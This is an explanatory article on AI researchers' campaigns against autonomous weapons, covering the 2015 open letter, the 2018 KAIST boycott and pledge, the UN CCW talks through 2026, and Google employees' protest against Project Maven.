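# AI researchers' campaigns against autonomous weapons, apart from existential-risk concerns

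## The 2015 open letter against autonomous weapons

On 28 July 2015, a group of researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics published an open letter calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. By the next day, more than 1,700 of their colleagues had signed it. The campaigns that followed have run alongside a better-known worry that a superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain) could kill everyone or permanently take control from humanity. The case against autonomous weapons does not depend on that worry, because it concerns what more limited machines can do in a war, whether they fail or work as their owners intend.

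The standard example, from the Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), is an armed quadcopter (a small drone with four rotors) that can search for and kill people on its own, using criteria a person set before launch. The letter excludes cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones "for which humans make all targeting decisions". Who chooses the target matters more than the type of aircraft, so a cruise missile that picked its own ship out of an enemy fleet would count as an autonomous weapon.

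Campaigners judge such weapons by a standard they call meaningful human control, which requires a person to decide on each use of force, not merely start the machine. The British disarmament group Article 36 brought the phrase into the debate in 2013. Governments prefer their own wording. The United States speaks of "appropriate levels of human judgement", according to *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* (2026), an AFP report in Gulf News. France rules out fully autonomous weapons but permits "partially autonomous" ones under a commander's "appropriate control". A French rear admiral told AFP that the scope of this control varies with the system and the operation. The American and French phrases both give governments more room than the campaigners would, since neither specifies what the person must decide or when.

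Organised opposition to autonomous weapons began before the letter. In 2009 the roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who wanted limits on military robots. In April 2013 a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Diplomats took up the subject in May 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and had met twice by the time the letter came out. AI researchers had so far played a small part. An ICRAC appeal in October 2013 drew about 270 signatures from computer scientists, roboticists and other experts.

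### The argument, step by step

The signers judged that the deployment of autonomous weapons was feasible "within years, not decades", practically if not legally. They granted that replacing soldiers with machines is good because an army loses fewer soldiers, and bad because it may therefore go to war more readily. They did not try to settle which effect matters more. For them, "the key question" was whether to start a global arms race in AI or to prevent one.

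The signers argued that if any major military power pushed ahead with autonomous weapons, the others would almost certainly follow. Unlike nuclear weapons, autonomous weapons need no costly, hard-to-get materials, so every significant military power would be able to mass-produce them, and they would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Once cheap and widespread, they would reach the black market, and from there terrorists, dictators and warlords. These buyers would find them well suited to assassinating people, destabilising nations, subduing populations and "selectively killing a particular ethnic group".

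The argument depends mostly on this step, which is a claim about where the process ends. The conclusion would follow even if the first army used its drones scrupulously, so long as its orders paid for the factories and brought down the price.

The signers also argued, with some open self-interest, that autonomous weapons could harm their profession. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building weapons and do not want others to tarnish the field by doing so, because a public backlash could deprive society of AI's benefits. They compared themselves to the chemists and biologists who supported the bans on chemical and biological weapons, and to the physicists who supported treaties against nuclear weapons in space and against blinding lasers.

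The laser ban is the closest of these precedents. States agreed on it in 1995, as a protocol to the same CCW, before blinding lasers had become an ordinary weapon of war. Armies could do without blinding lasers, but it is much less clear that they think they can do without autonomy. A ban on chemical weapons is easier to verify, because inspectors can visit a chemical plant and count shells in a depot, whereas the difference between a piloted quadcopter and an autonomous one may be a software update. The signers argued that autonomous weapons are dangerous because they are cheap, but their cheapness also makes a ban hard to verify.

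The signers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The word "offensive" excludes defensive systems from the ban, such as the automatic guns that warships use to shoot down incoming missiles, and "beyond meaningful human control" excludes machines that act on their own in some respects while a person still decides whom to attack. The signers defined neither term. That probably helped thousands of people agree on one page of text, but it left diplomats with the harder task of defining them.

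Every harm the letter lists comes from a weapon that works as its user intends, such as a drone that a warlord uses to hunt down an ethnic minority. Better engineering therefore makes the problem worse. The argument doesn't depend on machines that outthink people, form their own goals or disobey. People can accept it whether they fear superintelligence or consider it a fantasy, and the signers included both groups.

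### Who launched it and who signed

Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced the letter in Buenos Aires at IJCAI, one of the main international AI conferences. Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, is co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Walsh is a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a group concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had "helped organize" the letter, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). FLI hosted the text, verified signatures and kept the list of signatories. It directed journalists to Walsh and administrative questions to Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and co-founder of the institute.

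The number of signatures depends on the date and on who is counted. On 29 July 2015, Tegmark reported more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and more than 11,000 others. Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* reproduces an undated count of 2,274 researchers and 12,904 others, and Stop Killer Robots (2015) lists 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others, also undated. The Future of Life Institute page gives the highest count, 34,378, without a date or a breakdown by group. Researchers make up about one in seven signers in the three counts that separate the groups, so quoting the total as the number of AI experts overstates that number several times over.

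The researchers who signed had standing in the field, and fourteen were current or past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. The list on Portside includes Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two founders of modern machine learning, as well as Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Peter Norvig of Google and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research. Several of them held senior posts at companies with obvious military potential. Other endorsers included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Noam Chomsky, the philosopher Daniel Dennett and Stephen Goose, who directed the arms division of Human Rights Watch. Newspapers put Musk and Hawking in the headlines. Both men had warned of superintelligent machines the year before, so the letter was easy to mistake for another such warning.

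### Objections and replies

The robotics journalist Evan Ackerman published the first substantial reply within a day. He argued in *IEEE Spectrum* that no letter, declaration or treaty could keep people from building armed autonomous robots, because the parts were already sold in toy shops and the technology had too many peaceful uses to suppress. He also doubted that the machines were bad in themselves. He argued that robots might eventually tell fighters from bystanders at least as well as soldiers can, and that engineers can correct a robot's behaviour in a way that nobody can correct a frightened young soldier's. Since he thought armed robots were inevitable, he favoured making them behave ethically.

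Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the claim that a ban would be futile, because earlier weapons bans had done good without being perfect. The letter's reasoning supports them on this point more than Ackerman allowed. A hobbyist who straps a grenade to a quadcopter is dangerous, but the letter is about mass production by states, and a treaty has some influence over states and the arms companies that sell to them.

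On ethics, they argued that Ackerman's comparison assumes robots would fight the same battles in the same places as the soldiers they replace, which is like supposing that armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. They also argued that the comparison was inconsistent. Supporters of ethical robots believe that the trained soldiers of law-abiding countries break the laws of war so often that machines would do better, yet these supporters have to trust dictators and terrorists never to program the same machines to break those laws.

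Years before the letter, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, had made the ethical case for autonomous weapons at much greater length. He argued that robots need not protect themselves, so they can hold their fire in doubtful cases where a soldier would shoot first. He added that they feel no anger, take no revenge, can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and could report war crimes by the humans beside them. Arkin supported his case with a US Army survey from the Iraq war, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that troops should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a software component that checks each planned attack against the laws of war and blocks the unlawful ones. He still favoured a moratorium until the machines had shown that they could do better than people.

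Sharkey replied that the governor needs inputs no sensor can supply. The laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants and to weigh expected civilian deaths against military advantage. A camera can detect a person with a rifle, but whether that person is a fighter, a farmer guarding his goats or a soldier trying to surrender depends on context. Weighing deaths against advantage is a judgement for which a commander must answer. Image recognition has improved enormously since this exchange, which weakens Sharkey's point about distinguishing civilians from combatants, but reliability remains in dispute. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2026 that frontier systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", Gulf News reported.

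Arkin and the signers were largely arguing about different things. Arkin asked how a well-made robot in a law-abiding army would compare with a soldier, while the signers asked who would own such robots twenty years later. Even if Arkin were entirely right about the robot, the signers' argument would still hold, because a later owner could remove the robot's ethical governor.

### The forecast and the war in Ukraine

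Claims that autonomous weapons have already attacked people date back at least to 2021, when a UN panel of experts wrote that forces in Libya had used Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones against retreating fighters the year before. The panel said the drones could attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that a drone had killed anyone while operating that way.

In June 2026 the drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told *New Scientist* about a test from 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, Ukraine sent ten quadcopters to the front in a so-called Terminator mode, in which the software was to find and attack any target in a given area. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) reports that piloted drones then flew over to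 inspect the result and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers. The conclusion that the autonomous drones had killed them rests on that inspection. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

This evidence is thin. It comes from one man with drones to sell, speaking at an embassy press event two years afterwards, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the story as unconfirmed. If the story is true, the drone was very close to the quadcopter imagined in the 2015 letter, but cruder, because it was meant to attack whatever it found rather than search for people who met set criteria.

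In the second case, on 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and killed three civilians. Staples (2026) writes in *The AI drone that killed on its own* that investigators searching the wreckage found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that hobbyists can buy for a few hundred dollars, with software trained to recognise propane tanks. They found no antenna and no link to an operator. Ukrainian officials examined the remains of this drone and several others and believe they can prove that Russia lets AI choose the final target, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026). When the *New York Times* reported the strike in August, experts called these the first deaths that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop, according to Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian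 drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026).

Robert Sparrow, a founder of ICRAC, was not convinced by the example, although he wants a ban. In a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that a person had decided to attack gas cylinders, chosen the station and launched the drone towards it. "There's not an enormous amount of choice going on there," he said. The capacity was not new either. Israel's Harpy, a drone that loiters over an area until someone switches on an air-defence radar and then dives into the radar, has had it for a long time, and an American anti-ship missile can pick the most valuable vessel in a group. Sparrow saw novelty in Russia's use of the weapon, in a chip that almost anyone could obtain, and in the deaths of civilians.

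The case is borderline under the letter's definition. The drone picked out a tank by itself, and nobody could have called it back. But a human had made nearly all of the targeting decision, which makes the drone similar to the cruise missiles that the signers excluded. The three people died because the drone missed, so their deaths illustrate the danger of unreliable weapons, which the letter's argument does not rely on.

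The forecast of "years, not decades" was right, or close to it, on either case. So was the claim about cost, since the guidance computer sells at hobbyist prices. Ruberry notes that Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but resale markets supply it. The signers did not mention jamming, which now seems to be a strong motive for autonomy in Ukraine. Jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone, and a drone that can finish the attack alone gets around this. The gravest predictions have not come true so far. The users in these reports are armies, not terrorists or warlords, and in November 2026 the weapons were still not in widespread use.

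Armies increasingly use AI to propose targets, which a person then approves. This practice falls outside the letter's definition of autonomous weapons because a human intervenes in each attack. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy told AFP that American forces engaged as many as 1,000 targets a day in the 2026 war against Iran, which he cited as a sign of AI's growing role in generating targets. It is unclear whether the person approving targets exercises meaningful control at that pace, and Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations asked in the same report how anyone could ensure that the operator was not just a "rubber stamp".

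### The talks at the United Nations

The CCW has 128 member states and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. Its expert group on autonomous weapons drafted elements of a possible agreement from 2024 to 2026. In resolution 80/57, the UN General Assembly urged the members to finish that work "with a view to future negotiations". Stop Killer Robots (2025) counted 156 states backing the resolution. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's draft, and by August 2026 more than 70 had done so, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN meeting transcript.

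The CCW's Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the draft. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set that year as the deadline for starting negotiations. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting them, and halfway through the week Stop Killer Robots reported broad support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

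*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording was then weakened draft by draft. The account is detailed but partisan, as Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty. The original proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anyone in the room seemed to understand, and later an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two on Saturday morning the text still included the word "negotiate" and mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both. By half past three both had been removed, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal force remains open.

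They have until 2028 to do it. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that it might fall short, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". Tegmark, who had managed the letter's signatures in 2015, complained that states had decided it was enough "to just talk about the issue".

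Løvold concludes that governments which want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. Willing states did this when the CCW failed to ban anti-personnel mines and, later, cluster munitions, negotiating their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. Russia and the United States have not joined either treaty.

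## Toby Walsh's later campaigns and the 2018 boycott of KAIST

Toby Walsh, a British computer scientist, announced the 2015 letter with Stuart Russell. He works on automated reasoning, which uses computers to solve logical problems such as drawing up a timetable under many constraints. He doubts that superintelligence is a serious danger, but since 2015 he has repeatedly organised his colleagues against autonomous weapons. The signers of the 2015 letter could only ask governments to act, but over the next three years Walsh turned to people who could offer or withhold something themselves.

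### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh released his next letter in August 2017 in Melbourne, at the opening of that year's IJCAI conference. According to a press release from his university, in the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), 116 founders of AI or robotics companies from 26 countries signed it. They included Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal. The first to sign was Ryan Gariepy, founder of Clearpath Robotics, a Canadian firm that had until then been the only company to call formally for a ban. He said that autonomous weapons were about to arrive, unlike other possible forms of AI that "still remain in the realm of science fiction".

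In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), the founders who signed it ask states to work hard at preventing an arms race, to protect civilians from misuse and "to find a way to protect us all from these dangers". They do not ask for a ban, although the press release said they had urged the UN to ban the weapons. Fortune (2017) noted that the letter was "more circumspect" than the release.

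Founders could sign this text whether they wanted a ban, export controls alone, or only a rule about human supervision. The signatures are therefore good evidence that 116 founders were alarmed, but not that they agreed on a remedy. Gariepy, Russell and Walsh did call for a ban in the press release.

The founders also warned that someone might hack the weapons, a danger the 2015 signers had left out. Walsh later used the same point to argue against ethical robots. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears* (2018), he granted that engineers might program a machine to behave ethically, but said that "there's no program that can't be hacked" and that bad actors would remove any safeguards.

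That autumn, more than a hundred AI researchers in Australia signed a letter organised by Walsh that asked their prime minister to negotiate towards a ban. Bengio signed a similar letter to the prime minister of Canada.

### The laboratory in Daejeon

On 20 February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a state-run research university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence. Its partner was Hanwha Systems, the defence-electronics company of one of South Korea's largest conglomerates. In the Korea Times article *Hanwha, KAIST to develop AI weapons*, Jun (2018) reported that the two were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". Twenty-five KAIST researchers would work on an AI command system, navigation software for an unmanned submarine, an aviation training system and a technique for tracking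 objects. Hanwha hoped to finish all four by the end of the year.

None of these is a weapon. Jun's article also described AI weapons in general as arms that would "search for and eliminate targets without human control", and gave self-guiding missiles and armed quadcopters as examples. Others soon mixed this description with that of the centre's projects. *AI Experts Threaten to Boycott a University* (Meyer, 2018) said that the centre reportedly aimed to create software for missiles, submarines and armed quadcopters, and the boycotters later applied Jun's general definition to the centre's work.

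They still had good reason to ask questions. Park (2018) reports in *Global AI experts boycott KAIST over 'killer robots'* that the partners' own press release had announced that they were joining the competition in autonomous arms, and that the head of Hanwha Systems had spoken of combining AI with existing "weapons systems". An autonomous weapon also needs to track objects.

On 5 March Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, wrote to South Korea's foreign minister, copying KAIST's president, Shin Sung-chul. She asked whether the centre intended to build fully autonomous weapons, and reminded the minister that South Korean diplomats had told the CCW in 2015 that they were "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control" (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2018). Walsh also wrote to Shin. According to Hsu's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer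 Robot' Project*, Russell said that neither Wareham nor Walsh had received a reply as far as he knew, and that Walsh waited two weeks before proposing a boycott.

The boycotters published their letter on 4 April, five days before the CCW's expert group was to meet in Geneva. More than 50 researchers from 30 countries had signed, including Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Russell and Noel Sharkey. The *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018) lists only four signatories from American universities and none from South Korea.

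### How the threat worked

The signers said they would not visit KAIST, host visitors from it or contribute to any research project that involved it. The boycott applied to "any part of KAIST", not just the new centre, so it would have affected all 60 of the university's AI professors and, strictly speaking, researchers in other fields such as chemistry. It would last until the president gave an assurance that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

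The demand was small compared with the penalty for refusing it. KAIST did not have to close the centre, cancel the contract with Hanwha or give up military research. Walsh himself supported some military robots, usually giving the example of clearing minefields. A president with no plans for autonomous weapons could meet the condition by saying so in one sentence, and a refusal would have looked like an admission that KAIST had such plans.

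Research universities are unusually vulnerable to academic boycotts. Their scientists need co-authors, invitations and places abroad for their students, which academics elsewhere provide mostly as a courtesy and can withdraw without breaking a contract. A university's reputation also depends on what those academics think of it, and KAIST's was strong. It was 46th in the QS world ranking, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea" in Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018). Meyer thought the range of universities among the signers could give the boycott real force. The signers came from thirty countries, so KAIST could hardly have avoided the boycott by turning to researchers in another country.

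Walsh and his colleagues put pressure on KAIST, which needed the cooperation of other academics and so had much more to fear from a boycott than its partner, the arms company Hanwha Systems. Norway had excluded Hanwha from its state pension fund in 2008 over cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries have agreed to ban, but the group was still involved in making them ten years later. Hanwha Systems told the Korea Times that its parent company made the munitions, not Hanwha Systems itself.

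The threat was limited because the signers spoke for themselves and not for their employers, so their colleagues could have gone on working with KAIST. Ronald Arkin, the roboticist who had argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers, found it "a bit extreme" to boycott a whole university over one laboratory (Crowder, 2018). The boycott would indeed have harmed people with no connection to the centre, but a boycott of the 25 researchers alone would have given the president little reason to answer. Russell, who normally had "misgivings" about boycotts, thought this one appropriate because AI researchers had already shown broad agreement against the weapons. He compared their position to that of doctors, who refuse to take part in executions.

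### The reply and what it was worth

Shin answered within hours, saying that the threat had "saddened" him and that KAIST had no intention of developing "lethal autonomous weapons systems and killer robots". He also promised, in the signers' own phrase, that KAIST would do no research on "autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control". According to the Taipei Times (2018), Walsh saw two "significant concessions" in the reply but wanted to consult the other signers before ending the boycott. By 6 April, Reuters was reporting that the boycott had ended. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reproduces the organisers' press release, in which the 56 signers withdrew the boycott.

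Walsh called this "an overnight success" in a statement to New Atlas. He said that the researchers had privately asked KAIST for assurances more than a month earlier, and that KAIST gave them publicly the day after the announcement.

The boycott's success was limited. Shin denied that KAIST had ever planned such weapons, and if that was true, the boycott did not stop one. It also did not end the project, despite the headline on Hsu's article. Park reported that KAIST said on 5 April that it would keep working with Hanwha and continue its defence research. Russell acknowledged the limits of the result: "Short of repudiating the contract itself, this was the best we could hope for." The signers had won a public commitment from a named person, in their own terms, that anyone could later hold against the university.

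It is hard to say what would count as breaking that commitment. Walsh himself raised the most awkward case when he asked how anyone could keep meaningful human control over a submarine that is underwater and cannot communicate. KAIST was only writing the navigation software, which cannot be used to attack anyone by itself. But the same submarine with a torpedo and a rule for firing it would be an autonomous weapon, and Shin's promise did not prohibit Hanwha from adding both. Object tracking raises the same difficulty, because the code can be identical whether a person or a program decides to fire.

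Nobody was going to inspect the code, and the signers had not asked for access to the centre, regular reports or a definition of meaningful human control. KAIST's descriptions of the work varied. Shin's statement to Times Higher Education mentioned logistics, unmanned navigation and aviation training, while the description in the Taipei Times also included command systems and object recognition, the two tasks closest to targeting. KAIST had meanwhile removed its announcement of the opening from its website. Walsh was broadly satisfied, but he told CNN that he still had "a few question marks".

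### KAIST and Hanwha since 2018

Russell said at the time that many of the signers thought they would have to monitor KAIST. The university has since continued its military research, often with Hanwha. Its Institute for Security Convergence Research has groups for defence technology and autonomous systems, and degree programmes for military officers. In 2021 KAIST signed agreements with the air force and with Hanwha's space business. Chen reports in *KAI Sets Up Artificial Intelligence-Electronic Warfare Research Center* that Hanwha Systems also helped set up a centre for AI in electronic warfare on the KAIST campus.

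In July 2023 KAIST and Hanwha Aerospace, another company in the group, opened an "Autonomy Hub" for self-driving military vehicles. According to Kim (2023), in *Hanwha Aerospace, KAIST to jointly develop off-road self-driving techs*, researchers there are to develop vehicles that can navigate rough terrain without prior information and cope with jamming. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero Partners with KAIST to Develop Autonomous Driving Technology* reports that KAIST's new president, Lee Kwang-hyung, attended the ceremony.

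The South Korean government wants more of this work, partly because it is running short of conscripts. In October 2026 the defence ministry opened the first of five planned AI centres. According to *Korea unveils 1st defense AI center to power next-generation combat systems* (Jhoo, 2026), KAIST will support the Daejeon centre, which is to develop agentic AI (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves). Another centre will work on automated target recognition for the air force.

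Hanwha's AI work has moved closer to the weapons. Lee (2026), in *Hanwha chair calls for stronger defense AI capabilities*, reports that Hanwha Systems is developing AI-based naval combat systems and "automated engagement". Kim (2026), in *Defense companies accelerate developing systems integrating manned, unmanned weapons*, reports that Hanwha Aerospace is making its K9 howitzers increasingly autonomous. On 1 December 2026 Hanwha Systems announced a contract to develop a command system built on a large language model by May 2030. According to 류 (2026), in *한화시스템, 전장 판단 돕는 국방 특화 AI 개발…2030년까지 구축*, the system is to combine drone and satellite images, radio traffic and radar signals, assess threats and recommend suitable weapons to the commander. An AI command system was also the top priority of the 2018 centre, but the partners 류 names this time are cloud and IT companies, not KAIST.

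None of these reports shows that KAIST has broken Shin's promise. A vehicle that drives itself is not a weapon, and a commander who chooses from a list of recommendations still makes the decision, at least formally. But an unmanned vehicle that keeps going after jamming cuts its link is much like Walsh's submarine. If an army arms it, nobody can intervene while the link is down. The boycott seems to have changed what KAIST was willing to say about autonomous weapons, with little visible effect on its work for the armed forces.

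### The 2018 pledge

On 18 July 2018, at IJCAI in Stockholm, Max Tegmark announced a pledge whose key organisers included FLI and Walsh. More than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed it (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). Signatories included Google DeepMind, University College London, Musk, Bengio and Russell. The pledge has since reached 5,218 signatures.

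The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) commits its signers not to take part in or "support" developing, making, trading or using lethal autonomous weapons. Conn explains that the pledge does not cover drones under human control or systems that only defend against other weapons.

The reasoning had also changed since 2015, when the signers relied mainly on the danger of an arms race. The pledge's signers kept that argument but put a moral one before it, that people should never let a machine decide whether someone dies, partly because there might be nobody culpable for the death. The moral objection would apply even if a single careful army owned all autonomous weapons and never sold one.

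A signer who breaks the pledge faces no penalty except embarrassment, and the word "support" is vague. Someone who publishes a better method for recognising objects in video may help a weapons maker without having any contact with one, and the signers left each person to decide whether that counts. They still promised more than Shin, whose commitment covered research at one university, because their pledge extends to making, selling and using the weapons.

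Walsh has continued to speak out and has written further books for general readers, including *Machines Behaving Badly* (2022), on the ethics of AI. In 2022 Russia indefinitely barred him and 120 other prominent Australians from entering the country. He had criticised the Russian military's use of AI. The signers of the 2018 pledge meant to hold themselves to a standard while there were no international rules. Overton (2026) points out in *Killer Robots and the Failure to Regulate AI Warfare* that after 13 years of UN talks, governments have still not agreed on binding ones.

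## Google employees against Project Maven, and the protests since

On 4 April 2018, the day Toby Walsh and his colleagues announced their boycott of KAIST, the *New York Times* reported that more than 3,100 Google employees had signed a letter to their chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter asked Google to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses machine learning to find people and objects in drone footage. Because they wrote Google's software, the employees had more leverage than Walsh's group, which could only refuse to collaborate with a university, but they also had more to lose.

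### What Maven's software did

Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, started Maven in April 2017. American drones were recording more video than the military's analysts could watch, and the programme's first task was to develop software to help them (Gray 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*).

The software used ordinary image recognition. Humans first label the vehicles, people and other objects in many video frames. A program learns from these examples to find similar objects in new footage and marks them for an analyst, who judges what they are and whether they matter. The first trials, in the Middle East, used footage from the ScanEagle, a small surveillance drone, according to ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers* (2018). The Pentagon planned to move on to the larger Predator and Reaper drones, and eventually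 to Gorgon Stare, a set of airborne cameras that can film an entire town.

Maven did not meet the 2015 letter's definition of an autonomous weapon, because the software could not fire anything and people still decided whom to attack. Drones that carried it were still remotely piloted, and the signers had explicitly left such drones out of their proposed ban. A signer could therefore have worked on Maven without breaking any commitment made in the letter.

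### Google's defence and the academics' reply

Google relied on this distinction. A spokesperson said that the technology "flags images for human review, and is for non-offensive uses only". eWeek's *Google Employees Asking Company to Withdraw From Pentagon AI Project* (2018) reports that the company also said its models used only unclassified data, that any customer of its cloud service could get the same open-source software, and that the work was meant to save lives.

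The claim about human review described the system fairly. The term "non-offensive" is harder to accept, because eWeek described one aim of the programme as giving drone analysts better information for decisions about strikes. Software that finds a truck works the same way whether its user then sends an ambulance or a missile, and Google did not choose the user. The point about open-source software also helped Google less than it seemed to, because if the Pentagon could have the software anyway, Google's distinctive contribution was its engineers' help, which the employees wanted to stop.

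In May, ICRAC, the scholars' group that had opposed military robots since 2009, published its letter supporting the employees. More than 700 academic researchers had signed by the time ICRAC co-founder Peter Asaro wrote *Google's march to the business of war must be stopped* that month. The signers acknowledged that reports on Maven stressed the role of human analysts, but they expected commanders to be tempted "to attenuate or even remove human review" once they came to see the software as reliable. The Pentagon already planned to install image analysis on the drones themselves, including armed ones. The signers argued that it would then be a short step to letting a drone kill without meaningful human control.

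The technical half of this argument is strong, because a drone that can recognise a target and carries a missile needs little more than permission to fire. The other half is a prediction about what commanders will do, and they could keep a person in the loop for decades if they wanted to. So far the evidence from American forces fits "attenuate" better than "remove". In the 2026 war against Iran, people still approved the targets, but perhaps too quickly to think about each one.

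The signers also objected to how the American military chose drone targets, a problem that would remain even if a person carefully approved every strike. In "signature strikes", the military attacked people because their movements, watched from above over a long period, resembled those of militants. ICRAC pointed out that lawyers disputed the legality of these strikes and that analysts had indiscriminately counted adult men as militants. More accurate image recognition would not fix this, because an analyst could still wrongly treat a man as a fighter after the software had correctly identified him as a man.

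### The protest and what Google conceded

The employees asked Pichai to cancel Maven immediately and to publish and enforce a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Their letter eventually gathered more than 4,000 signatures, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

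The employees were asking for much more than the signers of 2015, because "warfare technology" includes piloted aircraft and perhaps the software that schedules their repairs. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technologies to third parties. They also made commercial arguments that Pichai could hardly ignore, warning that Maven would associate Google with arms contractors such as Raytheon, damage its brand and make it harder to hire good people.

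By 14 May, according to Gizmodo, about a dozen employees were resigning over Maven. Some objected to the work itself, others to how little the company had told them. In early June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, and on 7 June it published AI Principles in which it promised not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. That October it withdrew from the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract.

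Employees had wanted Google to cancel the Maven contract at once and make a promise about warfare, but it let the contract run out and promised only to limit its work on weapons. The sociologist Antonio Casilli, an early signer of the ICRAC letter, noted that the company still intended to work with the military. Pichai listed cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare and search and rescue as areas for that work. It was also unclear whether the principles would have ruled out Maven itself, since Google had always denied that its image recognition was weapons work.

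### Why the employees won

The best-known explanation for the success of protests like this one comes from Haydn Belfield of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. In *Activism by the AI Community* (2020), he attributes it to AI researchers' shared culture and their scarcity.

He borrows the idea of an "epistemic community" to explain the culture. This is a network of recognised experts who share beliefs about their field and want similar policies, such as the scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. AI researchers went to the same few conferences, published on the same free websites and felt a strong sense of responsibility for their work, so a protest at one company could quickly find supporters at others and in universities.

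AI specialists were scarce, which gave the employees bargaining power. Belfield defines this as the ability to impose losses on the other side for refusing an agreement while avoiding losses of one's own. Estimates of the number of AI specialists worldwide ran from about 22,000 to 300,000, and people with little experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year. Google would have struggled to replace employees who left, and they could easily have found similar jobs. Google also sells to the general public, which makes it more sensitive to bad publicity than a company such as Palantir, a data-analysis firm that depends on a few large clients. The employees' main weaknesses were that few of them belonged to a union and many had signed non-disclosure agreements.

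In an appendix, Belfield describes military AI as a game in which the government, a company's managers and its staff can each block a change. He suspects that the government and the managers thought the game had only two players.

This explanation fits Maven well, but scarcity cannot be the only factor. In June 2018 employees at Microsoft, Amazon and Salesforce, who were also hard to replace, protested against their companies' work for US immigration and border agencies, with less clear success. Google's employees may have had an advantage because AI researchers had been campaigning against autonomous weapons for years, so outsiders could immediately understand their concern, even though Maven was not an autonomous weapon.

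Belfield thought the employees' power might not last. Universities were training more specialists, companies might move from research to routine engineering that needs less skill, and members of a larger profession might have less in common. He also noted that protesters organised through mailing lists and chat rooms owned by their employers.

### What researchers said they would do

A year after the Maven protest, a survey measured how widely AI researchers shared the employees' views. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, contacted 3,030 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences. Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, 524 of them (17%) completed at least part of the questionnaire.

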